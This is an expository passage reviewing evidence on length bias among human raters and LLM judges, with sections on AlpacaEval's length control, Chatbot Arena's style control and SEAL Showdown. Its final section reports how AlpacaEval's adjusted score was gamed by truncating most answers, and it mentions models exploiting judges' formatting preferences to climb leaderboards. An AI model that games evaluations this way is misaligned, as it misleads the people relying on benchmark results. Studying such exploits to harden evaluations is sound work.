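Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was rewarding long, varied answers. For each 13-billion-parameter model, they measured the average number of unique tokens per answer, counting a repeated word once. This number had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's win rate, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens. The win rates it produced were generally higher than GPT-4's, but the two rose and fell together, with a linear fit explaining 91% of the variation. They concluded that the number of unique tokens matters a lot to GPT-4's verdicts, though they doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting them.

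I would be more cautious than that about what the correlation shows, if only because it compares averages for whole models.

 

Two judges can give a model the same win rate without making the same choices. Suppose a model's answer has more unique tokens than the competing answer on half of the requests. The dummy judge, which always prefers the answer with more unique tokens, gives the model a win rate of 50%. A judge that always preferred the answer with fewer would also give it 50%, while disagreeing with the dummy judge on every request.

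The correlation also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of training data and content. The models with the most unique tokens had mostly trained on chat-style requests, often with answers from stronger models. An answer that makes ten relevant points will usually contain more distinct words than one that makes two, so judging on content alone could produce much the same correlation. GPT-4 was the judge, so the result isn't direct evidence of human preferences.

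### What the human raters compared

Wang and colleagues did collect some human ratings. They recruited 18 annotators, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington, to rate answers to 332 instructions from two earlier test sets. The annotators could use Google to check answers. When two annotators rated the same examples, their agreement score was 0.84 on whether an answer was acceptable and 0.72 on which answer was better, with half credit when only one called a tie.

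The annotators compared Tülu, the 65-billion-parameter model tuned on the human + GPT mixture, with three others: ChatGPT, a 7-billion-parameter Tülu, and a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on the human mixture alone. None of these was trained only on FLAN data, so the 3.2% win rate can't be checked against human ratings. The human-mixture model comes closest. About 80% of its training examples came from Flan V2 and CoT, and the rest from Dolly and Open Assistant, which people wrote from scratch. The annotators preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tülu to this model.

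The human-mixture model also shows how far acceptability and preference can diverge. It beat the 7-billion-parameter Tülu by about 15 points or more on all five benchmarks, and the annotators found its answers acceptable more often. Yet with GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate against Davinci-003 was 43.4%, compared with 48.6% for the much smaller Tülu. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that pairwise ratings can hide a model's weaknesses. Brevity could produce this pattern, but they don't report the lengths of the answers the annotators saw.

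### Length, tasks, variety or content

FLAN-style models may have lost because raters liked longer answers, because the training tasks didn't match the requests, because the training data lacked variety, or because the answers were simply worse. No experiment in these studies isolated one of these causes, but a few comparisons come close. The human ratings point mostly to mismatched tasks and lack of variety, while length is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4's ratings than for the human ones.

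GPT4-Alpaca uses the same instructions as Alpaca but has longer answers, so the two datasets match in tasks and variety. The model trained on GPT4-Alpaca had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 21.9% for the model trained on Alpaca. Length is an obvious possible reason for the 41-point difference. Answer quality is another, because GPT-4 wrote the longer answers and is a much stronger model than Davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's. GPT-4 was also the judge, and may have favored a model that imitated it.

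The answers in the Baize and CoT training datasets are almost equally long, at about 53 tokens. Baize consists of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, and CoT consists of academic problems with worked reasoning. The CoT model did better on every benchmark except coding, but it won 6.0% of its comparisons, while the Baize model won 21.9%. The two models' answers to the test requests may still have differed in length, but the type of training task seems to matter beyond the length of the training answers.

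Human ratings give better evidence for this. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same lead author, compared GPT-3 models tuned on three datasets. Two were samples of about 50,000 examples each, one from SuperNI and one from T0's training data. The third was 82,000 examples that GPT-3 had generated, starting from 175 tasks that people wrote. On SuperNI's test tasks, the SuperNI model scored 49.5 for overlap with the reference answers, while the model tuned on generated data scored 39.9. But on 252 new requests of the kind users make, human raters clearly favored the model tuned on generated data over both of the others.

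Its training answers averaged only 19 words, and when one of the researchers checked 200 examples, only 58% had a correct answer. Its success therefore can't be explained by long or accurate training answers, and is probably due to the variety of the tasks. The generated data had more than 52,000 different instructions, including a request for a letter from a pet to its owner, and only 22% were for classification. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which uses the same 252 requests, describes SuperNI's tasks as made for research and skewed toward classification. Varied tasks may also have taught the model when to write more, which a 19-word average would not show.

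In 2023, GPT-4 rated LLaMA models tuned on these two kinds of data about equally. Against Davinci-003, the model tuned on Self-Instruct won 5.0% of its comparisons and the one tuned on SuperNI won 4.2%, a difference too small to rank them with 805 instructions. Because both models lost nearly every comparison, the test had little power to show which was better. *REFINE-AF* avoids this problem by using the earlier study's four-level scale, which grades each answer by itself.

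*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found a similar split with a different base model. It compared Flan-T5, a FLAN-style model with 11 billion parameters, with Flan-Alpaca, the same model tuned further on Alpaca's data. The extra tuning lowered the average score on five problem-solving benchmarks from 50.8 to 45.3. On 200 writing tasks, which ChatGPT graded from 1 to 5, it raised relevance from 2.58 to 3.51 and coherence from 3.15 to 3.46. Chia and colleagues attribute the writing gains to the greater variety of Alpaca's instructions. But Alpaca's answers are about twice as long as Flan V2's, and the relevance scale rewards covering a prompt in depth, so length could account for some of the gain.

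One of their examples shows that an answer can be both short and weak in content. The task was to discuss whether ethical concerns should constrain scientific research, explaining the arguments for different positions. Flan-T5 wrote two sentences, which said that the state has a duty to protect the public and that experiments on people who have no choice are immoral. The answer presents only one position. ChatGPT, as judge, gave it 2 out of 5 for relevance. StableVicuna, a chat model trained with human feedback, wrote three arguments on each side, then invented a new question about genetically modified food and began answering it. Its answer was many times longer than Flan-T5's and also got a 2.

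## Length preference and length bias in human raters

A length preference is the observed tendency of raters to choose the longer of two answers, whatever the cause. A length bias is the part of that preference that better content does not justify. When a FLAN-style model loses to models that give longer answers, the ratings are accurate if those answers are more useful, but they understate the model's quality if the answers are merely longer.

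### Three pairs of answers

Suppose a model answers the question about the seasons with "Summer." and a rater compares this with three longer answers:

| What the longer answer adds | The longer answer |
|---|---|
| Useful content | "Summer. The tilt makes the days longer and brings the Sun higher in the sky." |
| Padding | "Great question! The season you are asking about is summer, which is one of the four seasons. So the answer is summer." |
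| An error | "Summer, because the tilt brings the hemisphere much closer to the Sun." |

A rater who picks the longer answer in all three pairs shows the same length preference each time, but the three choices are not equally strong evidence of length bias. Picking the answer with useful content is usually good judgment. Picking the padded answer is the clearest sign of length bias, because that answer gives no more information than "Summer." A rater who cared only about content would call a tie or choose the answer that is quicker to read.

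A preference for the answer with the error is harder to interpret. (Earth is actually farthest from the Sun in early July.) A rater who spots the error and still picks that answer values something else more than accuracy. A rater who misses it picks the longer answer because they mistakenly believe it explains more, not because they like length. Both choices count as length bias under the definition, because the content isn't better. Telling raters to ignore length might help the first rater, but the second needs the time or knowledge to check facts.

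*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test of LLM judges that uses similar pairs. One set pairs an answer with an expanded version that adds only length, and another pairs a complete answer with a cut-down version. A judge that chooses by length alone picks the longer answer in both sets, while one that evaluates content clearly favors it only in the second. Researchers could run the same test on people, but the human studies described below used less controlled pairs.

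### The argument for bias

The simplest argument that raters are biased has two premises:

1. Raters choose longer answers more often than shorter ones.
2. The extra length adds nothing of value.

It follows that the preference is a bias.

Human raters usually prefer longer answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Stiennon and colleagues that people saw longer summaries as higher in quality. In RSI Arena, longer answers won 72% of the votes.

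The second premise is disputed, and as a general claim it is false, since longer answers often do contain more. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes research arguing that longer answers win with LLM judges mainly because they carry more information. But the argument requires only that raters choose longer answers more often than the content justifies.

Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers. The longer answer has better content in 60 pairs, the shorter in 20, and the two are equally good in the other 20. An unbiased rater who judged content perfectly and split the ties evenly would choose the longer answer 70 times. If real raters chose it 78 times, the bias would be 8 percentage points. Researchers need a separate measure of content quality to estimate this bias.

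In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), at least 736 clinicians compared models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote which. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The answers they preferred tended to be longer, yet longer answers were worse on average. Clinicians gave a negative accuracy score to 49.6% of the long answers and 24.1% of the short ones.

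This looks like the pair with the error repeated thousands of times, but harder cases may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, and the models did not all face the same cases. Individual comparisons are more informative. In only about 2% of the 5,168 comparisons with complete scores, clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower for accuracy, and in 4% they chose the one they had scored lower for harmlessness. They seldom knowingly gave up accuracy for length. In 39% of comparisons, though, the chosen answer had no advantage in accuracy, so something else must have decided most of those.

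Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit). They call the first group "surface" features, but completeness concerns content, and a clear answer is more useful. The result doesn't show how much length counted by itself. The two groups also overlap a lot, since a model with all the features reached only 0.731.

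### Reversing which answer is longer

Experiments that vary answer length give stronger evidence than studies that only observe it. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 30 legal tasks, such as analyzing a court order or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. In 1,530 comparisons, practicing lawyers chose the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

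That answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers could have been responding to quality, length or both.

To find out, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the same model write the weaker one again at greater length, still under instructions to produce lower-quality work. If the excellent answer had $w_E$ words and the weaker one had $w_B$, the target for the new version was

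$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

If the excellent answer has 1,000 words and the weaker one has 600, the target for the new version of the weaker answer is 1,400 words, so it becomes 400 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 400 words shorter. The researchers accepted a new version if it was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer.

Twelve of the original attorneys returned and judged 300 of their earlier pairs again in this form:

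| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent answer's win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 41.1. The attorneys had clearly favored the excellent answers before the change, but chose them less than half the time after it.

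#### Splitting the effect

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide the original advantage into two parts. $L$ is the part associated with length, and $Q$ is everything else that favors the excellent answer. Being longer helps the excellent answer by $L$ before the reversal, and being shorter hurts it by the same amount afterward:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

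Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $2L$, and adding them leaves $1 + 2Q$. In percentage points,

$$L = \frac{70.3 - 43.7}{2} = 13.3 \qquad Q = \frac{70.3 + 43.7}{2} - 50 = 7.0$$

The excellent answers were originally 20.3 points above an even split, and length accounts for about 66% of that lead. Under the model, they would have won 57% of the time if the answers had been equally long.

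These estimates are imprecise because they depend on only 12 people. The 95% interval for $L$ runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the one for $Q$ from 0.7 to 13.2. Length's share of the original lead could be from about 44% to 94%. These ranges are probably too narrow, since they ignore that judgments about the same task tend to be related.

A more basic problem is that $L$ measures more than bias. Yang and colleagues warn that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting an answer to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways. The model assumes that $Q$ stays the same. If rewriting instead improved the weaker answers enough to cut $Q$ by 10 points, that change would account for part of the drop, and the estimate of $L$ would fall from 13.3 to about 8.3.

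Better content could explain the whole drop only if the extra words made an answer written to a lower standard about as good as the excellent one, or better. That is possible, because a longer answer can cover more points and completeness was one of the six qualities. But it seems unlikely, because the model still had instructions to do worse on all six. Some length bias is therefore likely, but the experiment doesn't give a reliable figure for it.

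The size of the gap in length mattered surprisingly little. In the original comparisons, attorneys chose the better answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). Larger gaps presumably came with larger differences in quality, so we would expect the rate to rise whether attorneys cared about quality or length. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attorneys responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. Alternatively, very long answers may have annoyed them, offsetting any gain from better content.

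### Answers with deliberate flaws

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, planted flaws in machine-generated answers. Some contained factual errors, some had grammatical errors, and some were too short. Crowd workers, experts and language models compared the answers, and the researchers turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, which work much like the Bradley–Terry ratings described earlier. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

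The comparison resembles the pair with the error, except that the short answers were also flawed. Marking down an answer for leaving out something important is not a bias, but it is worrying that raters treated being too short as a worse fault than being wrong. That might be reasonable for a minor slip in an otherwise helpful answer, but not for most factual questions, because readers can see that an answer is short and ask for more, whereas they often can't tell that it is false.

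The crowd workers probably missed many of the errors, rather than noticing and forgiving them. In a second part of the study, Wu and Aji had raters score each quality of an answer separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This improved the ratings given by language models, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those given by crowd workers. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors but given them little weight, their separate accuracy ratings should have reflected the errors.

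### How much the preference varies

In some human preference datasets, raters hardly favor longer responses. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analyzed HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 response pairs for training models to be helpful and harmless. The chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

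The averages probably include the conversation before the final answer, which is identical for both responses. Including it doesn't change the 16-character gap but makes it smaller as a percentage. If the shared conversation made up three quarters of the text, the final answers would average a little under 240 characters, and the gap would be about 7%, not 2%.

Raters could be biased toward length even if the answers they chose and the answers they rejected had the same average length. HH-RLHF includes requests for things like cruel pranks on a classmate, where a brief refusal may be the best answer. If the better answer is often the shorter one, unbiased raters would choose short answers more often than long ones, and a bias toward length could make the averages equal. We also can't tell from the difference in average length how often raters chose the longer answer.

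#### Differences between languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 15 annotators compare answers in seven languages. They gave a verdict and a written reason for each of five criteria, including overall quality. The table shows how often they judged the longer answer better overall, adjusted for ties.

| Language | Comparisons | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 200 | 86.7% |
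| French | 103 | 78.0% |
| Urdu | 200 | 68.5% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 63.9% |
| English | 1,242 | 60.9% |
| Spanish | 86 | 58.4% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 58.3% |

One annotator's taste could easily move a language up or down the table, so the ranking does not establish that Hindi speakers like long answers more than Norwegian speakers do. Each language had only a few annotators, a single person judged each pair, and every language except English had just 19 or 20 instructions. The annotators also seem to have had very different habits. When asked which answer sounded more natural, those working in French called a tie 95.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those in Hindi.

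Differences in how well the models write may also matter. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers in Hindi, averaging 298 words, while three of the other four models averaged fewer than 180. If it wrote better Hindi than the others, longer answers would tend to win even if raters ignored length. But it also wrote the longest answers in Norwegian, where the preference for length was weak.

#### Raters who disliked a long-winded model

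Raters can also dislike longer answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training a small Qwen model to write longer texts. One used PrefBERT, a scoring model the researchers had trained on ratings of answer quality. Four of the researchers rated seven models' answers to 150 requests on a scale from 1 to 5, with the models' names hidden.

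| Model | Mean words per answer | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen, tuned on reference answers | 146 | 1.93 |
| Small Qwen, rewarded for similar meaning to a reference (BERTScore) | 180 | 3.23 |
| Small Qwen, rewarded for similar wording to a reference (ROUGE-L) | 182 | 3.31 |
| Small Qwen, no further training | 194 | 3.21 |
| Large Qwen, no further training | 220 | 3.61 |
| Small Qwen, rewarded by PrefBERT | 258 | 3.36 |
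| Small Qwen, rewarded by a general reward model | 710 | 2.55 |

Human raters gave the model with the longest answers the second-lowest rating, although GPT-4 as judge scored it about as highly as the model trained with PrefBERT. Li and colleagues report that the raters found the long answers wordy and full of unnecessary information.

Several features of the study made low ratings for long answers more likely. The rating criteria included conciseness. The raters had also developed PrefBERT, and answers of 710 words would have been easy to recognize even without the model's name. The model had learned to write up to the 1,024-token limit used in training, so some of its answers may have been cut off, and the raters did complain that its answers were incomplete.

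Raters scored the shortest answers lowest, and these were the closest in this study to the terse answers of a FLAN-style model. Li and colleagues describe them as vague and oversimplified, and some amounted to "I don't know", so raters had good reason to mark them down whatever their length. Ratings were highest for answers of about 200 to 260 words, which suggests that raters who prefer a paragraph to a single word may not prefer 700 words to 250.

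### Why raters might reward length

Researchers have proposed several explanations for a length bias, but have tested few of them directly.

The simplest explanation for length bias is that careful reading takes time. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) suggest that some visitors to a French government website modeled on Chatbot Arena don't read both answers carefully and go by length, tone or formatting instead. Yang and colleagues raise the same possibility for the attorneys in their study, who took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two answers and 4.7 minutes to score a single answer against a list of criteria.

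A rough calculation suggests that many attorneys skimmed the answers. Each attorney compared three answers to a task in three pairs, which took about six minutes at the median pace. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an attorney could read about 1,400 words in that time. The three answers probably totaled about 4,000 words, judging by the gaps and ratios between their lengths.

Neither group tested whether skimming causes the preference. An experiment could give some raters more time, or check that they had read both answers. Haste is unlikely to be the only cause, because the PRIMEAPE annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, were told to check facts when needed, and still tended to choose the longer answer.

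Raters may also take length as a sign of effort. This is reasonable to some extent with human writers, since a long, detailed letter usually takes more work than a short one, but much less so with a language model, which can produce a padded paragraph in seconds. None of the studies described here tested this explanation.

Raters may also prefer longer answers because length gives an answer more room to sound confident. Termignon and colleagues list a confident style among the things that may win votes without better information. Elhassan and colleagues tested a related idea, that clinicians dislike caution. They used software to flag answers that refused a request or escalated the case, and found that these features explained almost none of the clinicians' choices. But such answers were rare, and checking for refusals and escalation can miss overconfidence. Whether unearned confidence explains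 the preference for length remains untested.

The best-supported explanation for this preference is that longer answers seem more complete. In PRIMEAPE, annotators asked which answer fulfilled the request preferred the longer one 65.4% of the time, averaged across languages. The figure was 57.2% for truthfulness and 51.0% for safety, though frequent ties pull both numbers toward 50%. The clinicians' completeness ratings also helped predict their choices, at least in combination with length and clarity.

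This evidence is correlational and fits two explanations. Raters may have read the longer answers and found that they covered more, which would be a good reason to prefer them, or they may have assumed that a long answer was complete, which would be a bias. Showing people the padded answer about summer would help separate the two, because it looks more complete than "Summer." but covers nothing more.

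## Adjusting ratings for answer length

If raters favor longer answers more than the content justifies, a terse model's ratings are too low. Length control is a statistical adjustment that estimates what the ratings would be if the compared answers were equally long. It matters most for ratings from LLM judges, because they usually favor length even more than people do and their ratings make up much of the evidence against FLAN-style models.

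### How LLM judges compare with people

Mikhailov and colleagues had 12 LLM judges compare the same pairs of answers as PRIMEAPE's human annotators. Averaged over languages and criteria, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and the annotators chose it 60.2% of the time. The table shows the difference for seven of the judges, and how often each judge's verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

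| Judge | Choice of longer answer, judge minus human (points) | Verdict unchanged after swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +9.9 | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | 31.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | 41.9% |

The two small models at the bottom probably appear to have the least length bias because they were poor judges. When shown each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever came first both times in 45.7% of comparisons. A judge that always did this would be ignoring length, but it would pick the longer answer exactly half the time, which is less often than people do.

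On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer about as often as the annotators did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Most comparisons between a FLAN-style model and a chat model would have a length gap this large. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together, so the judges may have been rewarding extra content that mattered less to the annotators. People also have a length bias, so a judge that matched the annotators exactly could still be biased.

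Rewriting the answers gives more direct evidence. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, started with the answers of a tuned Llama model that did well on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. They altered all the answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Share of the original score lost |
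|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious tone | 96% |

Compressing the answers lowered their scores almost five times as much as putting an error in each of them. The model that compressed them was told to keep every factual claim, but heavy compression can still make a text hard to follow, so some of the drop was probably deserved. The small penalty for errors is harder to defend, unless the judge missed them. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also had the strongest length preference of the 12 judges in PRIMEAPE, and another judge might have penalized the compressed answers less.

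Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score each model on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Across models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. I wouldn't read the style figure as proof that style decided the verdicts, since the judges gave all their scores together and may have scored an answer highly on style because they liked it overall. But they did give high overall scores to models they did not consider concise.

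### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues adjusted AlpacaEval by fitting a regression, an equation that predicts the judge's choices from several factors at once. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the equation is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

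The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number $z$ into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers favor the tested model.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. It is like the difference between two Bradley–Terry ratings, but on a different scale.

In the length term, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so once an answer is much shorter than the baseline's, making it even shorter has little effect. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length in this model's comparisons.

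The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some requests, such as coding, than at others. Each instruction has a difficulty $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ values measure how much each model's results depend on it. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties from all the models together, then fitted the remaining parameters for each model separately so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others.

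To get the adjusted win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{adjusted win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Consider a terse model with a model term of +0.4, a length coefficient of 1 and an instruction term of zero. Its answers are always one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(-1)$ is about −0.76, the predicted raw win rate is

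$$\text{logistic}(0.4 - 0.76) = \text{logistic}(-0.36) \approx 41\%$$

Without the length term, the win rate is $\text{logistic}(0.4)$, or about 60%. The model loses most of its actual comparisons, but the regression predicts that it would win most if the answers were equally long. If its answers were two standard deviations shorter instead of one, the raw win rate would drop only to about 36%, because tanh levels off, and the adjusted rate would still be 60%.

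The adjusted figure still behaves like a win rate, so swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%. Others had proposed dividing the win rate by some function of answer length, but this generally loses that property.

#### Tests of the adjustment

Dubois and colleagues tested the method in 2024 by asking models either for as much detail as possible or for concise answers that still contained everything necessary. A good adjustment should keep a model's score fairly steady across these prompts. The table gives the win rates for the two prompts:

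| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (against its own normal answers) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

Claude 2.1 prompted for detailed answers ranked above GPT-4 Turbo prompted for concise ones on raw scores, but well below it after the adjustment for length. Mixtral's adjusted score hardly changed across prompts, while Claude 2.1's was still 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. That difference could be length bias that the regression missed, or the detailed answers could have been better.

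The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could be luck (the p-value was 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust its own ratings for length, so removing the length preference of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, brought the judge's ranking closer to raw human votes. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than the Arena's visitors did. It doesn't show how much of the visitors' own preference was bias.

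After the adjustment for length, commercial models, which often gave shorter answers, generally moved up the leaderboard. One version of GPT-4 went from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most, perhaps because their developers had been optimizing for AlpacaEval and the models had learned to write long answers.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

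Human votes have the same problem, and features other than length may also influence them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favor formatting such as lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models can exploit this to rank higher on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

In August 2024 the Arena's organizers introduced an adjustment that they call style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains. It covers four features of an answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The method adds them to the Bradley–Terry model:

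$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

The $\beta$ values are the models' strengths. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and its $\gamma$ measures how strongly votes follow that feature. The leaderboard estimates all of these numbers together from the votes, then ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

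The differences are relative. For length, the calculation starts with

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

and then rescales the result so that the four features are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike. The relative measure seems better suited to terse answers, since readers are much more likely to notice a doubling from 20 tokens than an extra line in a long reply.

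LMSYS published these coefficients for three versions of the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. An answer that exceeded its rival by one standard deviation in lists would win only 51%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

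Small formatting coefficients can still change a model's rank substantially if its style is unusual. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini only to 8th. The leaderboard allows ties, so some of these changes in rank reflect fairly small differences in rating.

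Style control became the default view of LMArena's text leaderboard in 2025, apparently in May. But according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model that August, because style had different effects there. A single coefficient for length therefore averages over uses in which length may matter differently, such as looking up a fact and asking for advice.

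### SEAL Showdown

The AI data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, but collects votes during ordinary conversations. Users of its chat application occasionally see a second answer beside the one from the model they are talking to, with both names hidden, and can choose either answer or call them both good or both bad. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (Ties account for the rest.)

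Showdown adjusts for differences in token count, formatting and loading time. The three systems compare as follows:

| | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Arena style control | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the answers | An LLM judge | Visitors to a website | Users of a chat application |
| How it measures length | Difference, with diminishing effect | Difference relative to the total | Difference in tokens |
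| Length coefficient | One per model | One for all models | One for all models |
| Other features | Instruction difficulty | Headers, bold, lists | Formatting, loading time |

Adjusting for length alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Both wrote unusually long answers. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th.

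Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that the regression could be missing some other cause. One possibility is that models which reason for longer before replying give better answers. In that case, adjusting for loading time penalizes a model for the extra reasoning that improved its answer.

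### When length carries content

A length coefficient can reflect useful content rather than a bias toward length. Suppose a judge has no length bias, and each additional useful point in an answer raises the judge's log-odds of choosing it (the input to the logistic function) by 0.5. Suppose also that answers one standard deviation longer contain one more useful point on average. A regression that includes length but has no measure of content would still give a length coefficient of 0.5 per standard deviation.

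Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation shorter than its rival's and leave out one useful point, but are otherwise just as good. The model wins about 38% of its comparisons, which is fair because its answers are less useful. Setting the length term to zero would raise its win rate to 50% and make the two models look equal.

Adjusting ratings for length can remove real differences in quality, because an answer's length is often related to how good it is. Some other adjustments don't have this problem. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a correction from May 2026 for votes that favored whichever model appeared on the left. An answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so this correction doesn't remove any real differences between models.

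Defenders of length control reasonably reply that raw ratings are also wrong if any of the length preference is bias, and the reversal experiment with attorneys suggests that some of it is. If length coefficients reflect both bias and useful content, a fair rating for a terse model lies between its raw and adjusted ratings, so a leaderboard that publishes both gives readers a range. Reporting only the adjusted rating means assuming that the whole length effect is bias, which is as strong as assuming that none of it is.

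Better statistics alone won't settle where in that range the truth lies, because nobody assigned answer lengths at random. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be right. The organizers said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

### Gaming the adjusted score

Developers can also exploit the adjustment itself. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the model lost when its answers were short and won when they weren't, the regression attributed the losses to length. The adjustment raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

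The remedy was regularization, which penalizes large values of $\phi$ during fitting. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only where the model term can't explain them. This cut the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. The manipulation still gained 8.5 points, compared with 40.8 points under a simpler method that averages a model's win rate on its longer and shorter answers.

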